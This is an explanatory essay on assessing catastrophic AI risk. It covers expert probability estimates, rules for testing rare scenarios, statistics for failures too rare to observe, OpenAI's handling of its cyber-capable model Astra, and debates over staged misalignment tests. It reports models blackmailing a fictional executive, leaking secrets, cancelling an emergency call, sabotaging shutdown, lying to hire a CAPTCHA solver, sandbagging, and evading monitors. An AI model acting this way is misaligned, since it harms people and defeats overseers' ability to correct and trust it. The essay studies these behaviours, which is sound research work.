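Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without such AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. These ranges overlap, so someone could believe that the risk today is higher than Righetti's central estimate of the risk with advanced AI. Much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever try, applies to both cases, so the overlap doesn't mean AI would have no effect. Eleven reviewers gave similar median estimates of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. But they had access to Righetti's analysis, and Righetti also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study,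 so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

### Comparing very different risks

Choosing tests also means comparing risks that have little in common. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and organisations continued their existing practices, with "dangerous capabilities" highest at 21.5%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less measurable damage to civilisation.

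If the 24 risks were independent, these answers would imply a chance of nearly 90% or more of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. But the categories overlap heavily, so the experts were not necessarily predicting such a high chance. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

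Choosing tests from these figures would produce a different list from the developers'. Even with practical safeguards, the experts gave five risks a probability above 10%, including extreme concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. OpenAI tracks none of those three in its Preparedness Framework. A high probability makes the lack of a test harder to dismiss, although evaluators may not be able to test for the risk before release.

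### What "low" commits a developer to

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the risk from their models without publishing a probability for each scenario. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It gave a figure for the size of the sabotage it worries about, such as a relative increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but not for the probability of that sabotage.

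OpenAI leaves its estimates of probability and severity out of its legal framework, which describes levels of capability instead. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds enough safeguards. Because it doesn't give a number for "acceptable", outsiders can't check whether it has kept that promise. Other companies have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

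These words show that Anthropic considers novel weapons a greater risk than automated research, and that it became more worried about misalignment in August, when it raised that rating from "very low" to "low". But "very low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Without figures, readers can't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk of misalignment had doubled or grown a hundredfold, and nobody can later score its judgement as they could a numerical forecast.

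### The dispute over unreliable numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting numbers on these risks can make matters worse. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid using physics and records of smaller impacts. People who forecast human extinction from AI have neither comparable cases nor an established theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

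A good record on ordinary forecasts is weak evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of at least ten thousand. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

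They object to using extinction forecasts in public policy, but accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. Most decisions about which tests to run are still private, although laws such as SB 53 now give companies' risk assessments a public role. The objection is also weaker for scenarios with more evidence behind them. There is a long record of ransomware attacks, very little record of engineered epidemics, and none of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. SaferAI originally designed its method to cover loss of control as well, but now says it is taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.

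SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* bases its case for numerical estimates on the history of nuclear safety. In 1975, the US regulator published its first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor failures as the main source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with failures of that kind. Reviewers could also challenge the study's assumptions one by one because it stated them explicitly.

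Evaluators who avoid numbers still have to guess how likely each scenario is. A company that tests whether a science graduate could make a known weapon, but doesn't test for political manipulation, has judged the first more worth its time. Writing down the probabilities behind such a choice lets others question them, though a precise figure can make a weak guess look more reliable than it is.

The nuclear comparison also has limits. In the discussion below SaferAI's article, one critic argued that nuclear safety relies much more on calculation than does a model built from experts' guesses about cyberattacks. This critic would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, so that they could allow for effects that a fixed formula omits, such as criminals flocking to a profitable attack or companies improving their defences. The critic added that if experts agree about each step but disagree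 about the total, the organisers' formula obscures the real disagreement.

SaferAI replied that experts who answer only the broad question may each picture a different attack, and that the detailed version shows where the risk comes from. It cited older research in favour of narrow questions, but conceded that it had lacked the time and money to compare the two approaches itself. Until someone makes that comparison, the steps are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how much damage will occur.

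Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for more than one number. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one-sixth of the sides have a star, and at most four-sixths could. Lohn calls the lower fraction belief, which is the strength of the evidence for something, and the upper fraction plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against it leaves open. A single estimate, such as the one in three you might infer from the sides you have seen, doesn't show how far apart the two are.

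Two experts could both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, one with strong evidence that it probably won't happen and the other with almost no evidence either way. A test could teach the second expert much more, which is a reason to run it even though the probabilities are the same. But plausibility in Lohn's sense is highest where people know least, so it can't by itself distinguish a neglected danger from a far-fetched story that nobody has investigated.

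## How unlikely scenarios are kept or dropped

A tail scenario is one that evaluators judge very unlikely but very harmful. Even when they have a rough probability for it, they need a rule for deciding whether to test it. In a hypothetical case, evaluators estimate a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model will help a small group release an engineered virus that kills ten million people. Whether they keep this scenario depends heavily on the rule they use.

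### Five rules for a one-in-a-million catastrophe

The simplest rule is a probability cutoff. An evaluator who ignores everything below one in 100,000 per year drops the virus scenario, even if the virus would kill everyone. A cutoff keeps far-fetched scenarios from crowding the list, but the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides them. A danger with a yearly chance of one in 50,000 passes as a single entry. If someone splits it into ten equally likely versions, each with a different virus, every version has a chance of one in 500,000 and falls below the cutoff. Without published probabilities, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses a cutoff informally.

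Evaluators can instead rank scenarios by expected harm. The virus scenario then counts as ten expected deaths a year, fewer than the 50 from a hospital attack with a one-in-ten chance of killing 500 people. This method keeps unlikely catastrophes under consideration, but it relies on the probabilities that people estimate worst. If the true chance of the virus attack could be ten times higher or lower, the expected deaths could be anywhere from one to 100, and at the high end it would rank above the hospital attack. Anyone can also move a scenario up the ranking by imagining more deaths. Some frameworks contain a loose version of this rule. OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" when it judges the risk left after safeguards, and Google wants safeguards to be proportionate to a risk's expected impact.

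A rule of reasonable foreseeability keeps the virus scenario despite its low probability, because biologists have warned about AI-assisted epidemics for years. The rule excludes an equally likely disaster that nobody has described, so publicity can put a scenario on the list without making it more likely. California's law also requires a risk to be "material", and a developer could argue that a one-in-a-million risk does not qualify.

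A planner who uses a reasonable worst case starts from a kind of risk, discards its highly unlikely versions and prepares for the worst that remains. For engineered outbreaks, the planner would discard a version that kills ten million people but might keep one that kills several thousand. Evaluators would still test whether a model helps engineer viruses, because the two outbreaks share many steps. But safeguards that are adequate for the smaller outbreak may fail in the larger one.

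The last rule puts the burden of proof on developers, who must act unless they can rule a danger out. No practical test can show that the virus attack has zero chance of happening, so evaluators would keep that scenario and almost any other that someone can describe. OpenAI applies the rule more narrowly, to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold already in its framework, so it needs another rule for choosing the thresholds.

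### Nuclear, banking and national planning

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers drew on nuclear energy, finance and national security when they wrote their frameworks, because all three fields separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

Nuclear regulators screen accidents by frequency. They set aside sequences of failures that are rare enough, even catastrophic ones, and require a plant to withstand the rest. This works because a reactor has a fixed design and its components have long failure records.

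In stress tests, bank supervisors specify severe but plausible conditions, such as a deep recession, and calculate whether each bank could survive them. They don't need an exact probability for the recession, although they would exclude a one-in-a-million collapse of the whole economy as implausible. Every bank in a test can face the same conditions, so supervisors can compare the results. AI developers now mostly write their own scenarios, but evaluators could test different developers' models on the same ones. However, evaluators have no inventory of what a model can do, while supervisors know what a bank owns and how similar loans fared in past recessions.

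The UK government uses reasonable worst cases in its National Risk Register, which helps officials decide what to prepare for. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher minimum for financial damage, at hundreds of billions of dollars.

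All three fields have records of past accidents, recessions or emergencies, which AI evaluators mostly lack. The systems they test also don't have a fixed design. Developers replace their models every few months, and customers connect them to tools that change what they can do, so a frequency measured in March may be wrong by June.

Intent also complicates judgments about which scenarios are unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum points out that risk management in aviation deals mainly with unintentional failures, while AI frameworks focus more on misuse. A valve won't fail more often because regulators ignore that possibility, but an attacker may choose a route because regulators have ignored it.

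### Why clean tests leave room for rare failures

Evaluators might hope to replace a guessed probability with a measured one by running a model many times. If the model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably consistent with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

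Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. It gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval and works for more than about 30 trials.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
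|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 trials still can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but reducing the upper limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

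Even these limits hold only if the trials are independent and similar to real use. Three thousand rewordings of one request provide much less information than 3,000 different requests. If a model recognises the tests and behaves better during them, the limits apply only to its behaviour under test.

Using real conversations makes trials more realistic, but the sample can still be too small to include rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had unreleased OpenAI models continue earlier ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias this introduces.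 Oversampling would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability or tool that the earlier conversations don't use.

Evaluators can also miss rare failures on requests they have already tested. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When they took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

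Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the change. If the altered version gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

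The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. Angell and colleagues also found that a harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one request may therefore not hold for another.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with a one-in-a-million chance looks safe to someone who tries it once, but it is still riskier than a query with a one-in-a-billion chance.

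Jones and colleagues then take the ten riskiest queries in the sample and measure how quickly the risk rises as queries get rarer. They convert each query's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores will often fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers extend that line to the size of the planned deployment.

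This means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000, and doing so again gives 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. Evaluators who had seen no misbehaviour in 1,000 queries could predict that someone would eventually find a query that produces it about once in 60 attempts.

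The forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the sample and on the test queries coming from the same source as deployment queries. It is also sensitive to chance because it uses only ten queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Evaluators should care most about underestimates, because they give false reassurance. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce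 one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability that it would produce any useful instructions.

They also asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the instructions that described its job. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the model favour the bad answer, and those are the cases where evaluators most need a forecast.

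Real deployments pose a harder problem than these experiments, in which the largest deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the sample. Popular models answer billions of queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kinds of query change, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. The method can fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks, because the riskiest ordinary prompts then provide little information about the dangerous ones, and better statistics can't make up for that.

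Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game with a secret password and about 14 in a grid with traps. They also designed the training to discourage the model from becoming riskier just to make the forecast come true. The approach is promising for known behaviours, but the two settings are much simpler than a catastrophic attack.

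*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models consume extreme amounts of resources. The probabilities varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so evaluators can't safely apply an estimate to a new model or a new group of users. All these methods also require someone to name the behaviour and find a way to score it, so they can show that a listed scenario is more likely than it looked but can't identify scenarios that nobody thought to list.

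### What followed when OpenAI could not rule out a danger

OpenAI announced its most consequential use of the "cannot rule out" rule on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It describes evaluations of Astra, then unreleased, over the previous few days. The night before the announcement, the company concluded from the results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

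A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use in which the model could take actions. It said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. By 18 August, OpenAI had moved some of the work to more secure environments, but a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold.

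The two-week pause in training that summer had a different cause, the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Both events contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the "cannot rule out" decision alone.

OpenAI applies the same burden of proof on a smaller scale in its new monitoring system. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

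On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, after finding that it could discover unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. By then, the company had already restarted a large training run it had put on hold. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the safeguards included training against harmful requests, a stricter refusal policy for high-risk users and monitoring for misaligned actions. The company initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

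The rule therefore brought the safeguards forward by several weeks but did not prevent the release. OpenAI itself decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. According to the safety overview, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI said it was still investigating what this meant for its ability to monitor future models. If OpenAI had been required to rule out every such danger before release, it could not have launched Astra that week.

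### The case against acting on what nobody can rule out

Acting on an unproven danger can be expensive. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used for the activity it monitored. It also said securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". A large company can absorb these costs more easily than a small one, so a strict rule could reduce competition.

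The restrictions also burden customers. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that the restrictions would keep some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If criminals are already attacking those organisations with other tools, restrictions meant to prevent an exceptional attack can leave the organisations more exposed to ordinary attacks.

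A specialist who spends a month trying to rule out a remote danger can't spend that month on fraud or common ransomware, which are far more likely to hurt someone that year. Evaluators who follow the rule also have no natural point at which to stop, because each new test reduces the remaining doubt without eliminating it.

False alarms are another objection. Astra provides little evidence about how common they are, because OpenAI later concluded that its suspicion was correct. Suppose a developer checks a model for 20 dangerous capabilities, only one of which is present, and its tests rule out 14. The developer has to act on the other six, five of which are false alarms. Staff may then take the next alarm less seriously. To address this problem, Google lets its staff update an alert threshold if the model that reached it turns out to be far from dangerous. That makes sense when a test was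 too easy, but repeatedly raising the threshold would also shorten the warning before a real danger.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as ruling out a danger. A developer with poor tests can rule out fewer dangers, which gives it a reason to improve the tests. But it could instead rule out a danger on weaker evidence. OpenAI describes its threshold decisions as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell if it has lowered its standard.

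Defenders of the rule can answer that one of the two possible mistakes costs far more than the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a month's delay costs $200 million and that the safeguards would prevent $100 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. The delay is then worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%. After Astra's August results, a much higher estimate would have been reasonable. For a one-in-a-million danger, the same delay would prevent only $100,000 of expected damage.

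## Staged misalignment tests and the charge that they are contrived

Evaluators who suspect that a model would misbehave in some rare situation can simulate it, using an invented company and emails and tools that affect nothing outside the simulation, and see what the model does. Many of these simulations are stress tests, which put a model under more pressure than it would normally face. Critics object that a skilled writer can get almost any model to misbehave, so a high rate of misconduct in a test is a poor guide to ordinary use.

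### How a staged test is built

The best-known example is a blackmail test that Anthropic first described in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A month later it published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of 16 models from several developers. In the study's main scenario, the model handles a company's email. It learns from the messages that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down and replace it. The researchers count how often the model threatens to expose the affair.

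Evaluators stage a misalignment test by giving the model a role and a goal, creating a conflict, leaving an opportunity to misbehave, and removing the easy alternatives. Each choice affects how often the model misbehaves and how realistic the scenario is.

The role includes the model's job, its tools and sometimes its name. Willison's blog post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, says Anthropic's first version had Claude Sonnet 3.6 operate a simulated computer as the email agent of an invented firm. An agent that can send email without approval can carry out a threat, while one that only drafts replies needs a person to send them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a related scene about sabotaging cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scene had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Businesses often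 rename their assistants, so changing the name can increase misconduct without making the scene less lifelike.

The goal in a staged test gives the model a reason to prefer one outcome. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) contrasts Anthropic's study with an earlier one that told models to pursue their goal at all costs, an instruction few customers would write. Anthropic used milder goals, such as serving American interests, and didn't tell the models how to rank them. In some versions it gave no explicit goal, and the models still misbehaved at high rates.

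The conflict in the blackmail scene is the model's planned replacement. The system card, which Willison quotes, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when the emails implied that its replacement had different values. When the emails described a more capable replacement with the same values, it still blackmailed in 84% of runs. The planned replacement is realistic, since companies replace their models every few months.

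The email about the affair gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. In a real inbox, such a message would be among thousands of routine ones, but Anthropic placed the important facts close together. It acknowledged that this may have made blackmail unusually obvious to the model. It also suggested a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may tend to use whatever information a scene supplies.

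Anthropic removed the alternatives to blackmail by adding emails in which colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib thinks many of the models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. In a system card passage that Quartz reproduces, Anthropic said the model could only blackmail someone or accept its replacement. Limiting the model's options in this way was the main reason critics called the test artificial, and Fortune (2025) described it as "highly contrived".

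Evaluators have a practical reason to accept some artificiality. Rare misbehaviour in a gentle, lifelike scenario may take tens of thousands of runs to find. If a model misbehaves in most runs of a harsher scenario, evaluators can study the behaviour right away.

### Sixteen models and three scenes

In one of the two other main scenarios in Anthropic's study, the model works for a company whose new direction conflicts with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asks it for confidential plans. The researchers assured the model that it would not be replaced for refusing. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates ranging from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others.

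In the most extreme scene, Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Anthropic itself labelled this scene highly unrealistic. Willison reproduces the results for five models that appear in the charts for both the blackmail and the emergency scenes, with 100 runs of each:

| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cancelled the emergency call |
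|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate of the five but was the most likely to let Kyle die. GPT-4.5 did much better in the emergency scene, cancelling the call in 7% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled it. Evaluators therefore can't use a model's rate in one scene as a general score for how dangerous the model is.

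Even small changes to a scene make comparisons unreliable. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original blackmail prompt, so Anthropic tested them with an adapted version. iAfrica reports that o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. These models may be safer, but the adapted scene may also have been less provocative. Researchers revise their scenes during development too. In the code Anthropic published, Willison found a change to the emergency scene described as "better murder prompt". Revising a scene until it produces the behaviour is normal in a stress test but would be a serious flaw in a survey of typical conduct.

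Anthropic also ran control versions that removed the reason to misbehave. No model blackmailed anyone in these, and the only leak came in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. For the emergency scenario, Anthropic excluded models that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs. The controls are good evidence that the models weren't just making random errors, but weaker evidence that they weren't playing along with a story, because removing the reason to misbehave also removes most of the story.

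The researchers then told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. Salib concludes that models which can recognise tests will probably behave worse in real use. This may be right, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning it a belief at random, so whatever led it to take the scene seriously in some runs could also have made blackmail more likely. Its written reasoning also may not have reflected what determined its behaviour.

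### Why the models blackmailed

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic have since considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had encouraged it, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous body of text.

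Pretraining text includes science fiction about dangerous machines. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character might. To test this, they trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them about blackmail. Misconduct fell significantly. Adding more stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic also named pretraining as the root cause in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

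If this explanation is right, the critics are partly right too, because the drama of the scene contributed to the result. But a model that starts acting like a villain while controlling a real inbox can still send a real threat. The explanation also changes the remedy. A company that thought its model had a fixed desire to survive would try to remove that desire, whereas Anthropic needed to teach its models how to behave in more kinds of situations.

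The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and its close relative Sonnet 4.5 on scenes similar to the test, which partly hid the problem. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, yet in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenes.

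Kutasov and colleagues measured this difficulty. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the average rate of misconduct across three staged tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well. Because these conversations differ so much from the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations. Training on them also produced better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

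Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the study could not have been in those models' pretraining data, though it may be in the data of later models. They also caution that a result of zero applies only to the current tests, and that they can't rule out other situations in which Claude would act harmfully.

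### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported a simpler test. A model solves a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, it is told that its next request will trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so it could continue. It sometimes did so even when Palisade had warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply.

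Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a different explanation. The company's researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down, so a model that looked through some files before complying counted as a failure. These figures therefore aren't comparable with Palisade's, which count only successful sabotage.

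| Conditions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The model had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When it failed to allow the shutdown despite the warning, its written reasoning showed that it was trying to complete the task or save its progress. Once the researchers stated which instruction took priority, it allowed the shutdown every time, even under threat of permanent replacement. The same wording worked for o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and that this environment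 provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

After a thousand runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, and the researchers acknowledge that resistance could return in more runs or in a different environment. They also warn that an agent could do harm nobody intended, because people can't anticipate every conflict between the instructions they give it. They classify this as a risk of accidents, not as evidence that models pursue their own ends.

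Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with a different result. Telling models that the shutdown took priority over everything else mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade thought that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could fully explain the resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than the wording Google DeepMind had used, so two instructions that mean nearly the same thing to a person can affect a model differently.

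The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Palisade says it never claimed that the models had a general desire to survive, and it accepts that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to finish the task. They still disagree about how worrying such a drive is. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's article, one critic pointed out that being shut down interferes with almost any goal, so a model that works this out has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its task. The critic added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that, to explain the results, it is enough that the model saw that this shutdown would stop this task. An experiment with a single kind of task can't settle whether models will reason the same way about other tasks as they improve.

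*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes between claims that people have drawn from these experiments. There is some evidence for the claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. A much stronger claim is that future models will resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper adds that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance, which a reader who hears only about o3 and Grok 4 would miss.

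### The comparison with talking apes

The broadest critique of this research comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began with striking stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe, on seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly begged for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming, though they don't think scheming is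 impossible or even unlikely in future models.

Critics of this research object first to its reliance on anecdotes. In one story from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the model hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. Without the full transcript, readers can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

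Some experiments also have weak controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning about sandbagging, but models that were just following instructions would do the same. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's main finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

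Critics also argue that researchers lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming and rely on menacing stories instead. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. Many shutdown tests have the same structure but concern the model's survival. Google DeepMind's results support this criticism, since the alarming behaviour disappeared once the model knew which instruction took priority.

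The blackmail study is one of their examples of a leading set-up. They write that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal. This is unfair as a complaint about disclosure, because Anthropic said so prominently in both the system card and its announcement of the study. But disclosure doesn't answer the underlying objection, which is that the study can't show how common blackmail would be in a less contrived scenario.

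Finally, Summerfield and colleagues criticise language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models without enough evidence. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without becoming one offstage. Defenders of this language answer that users deal with the character, so its apparent goals are what matter for safety. Both sides have a point. If a model plays a ruthless agent in a test, evaluators need to know which real situations would bring out the same character. The effect of changing Claude's name suggests that fairly small details can bring it out.

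### What one alarming run can prove

Defenders of stress tests say the tests are meant to show what can happen, not how often it will. That is enough to answer some questions. If a developer claims that its model never blackmails anyone, one clear case refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. One success can also show that a model has an ability, if the task is too complex to complete by luck.

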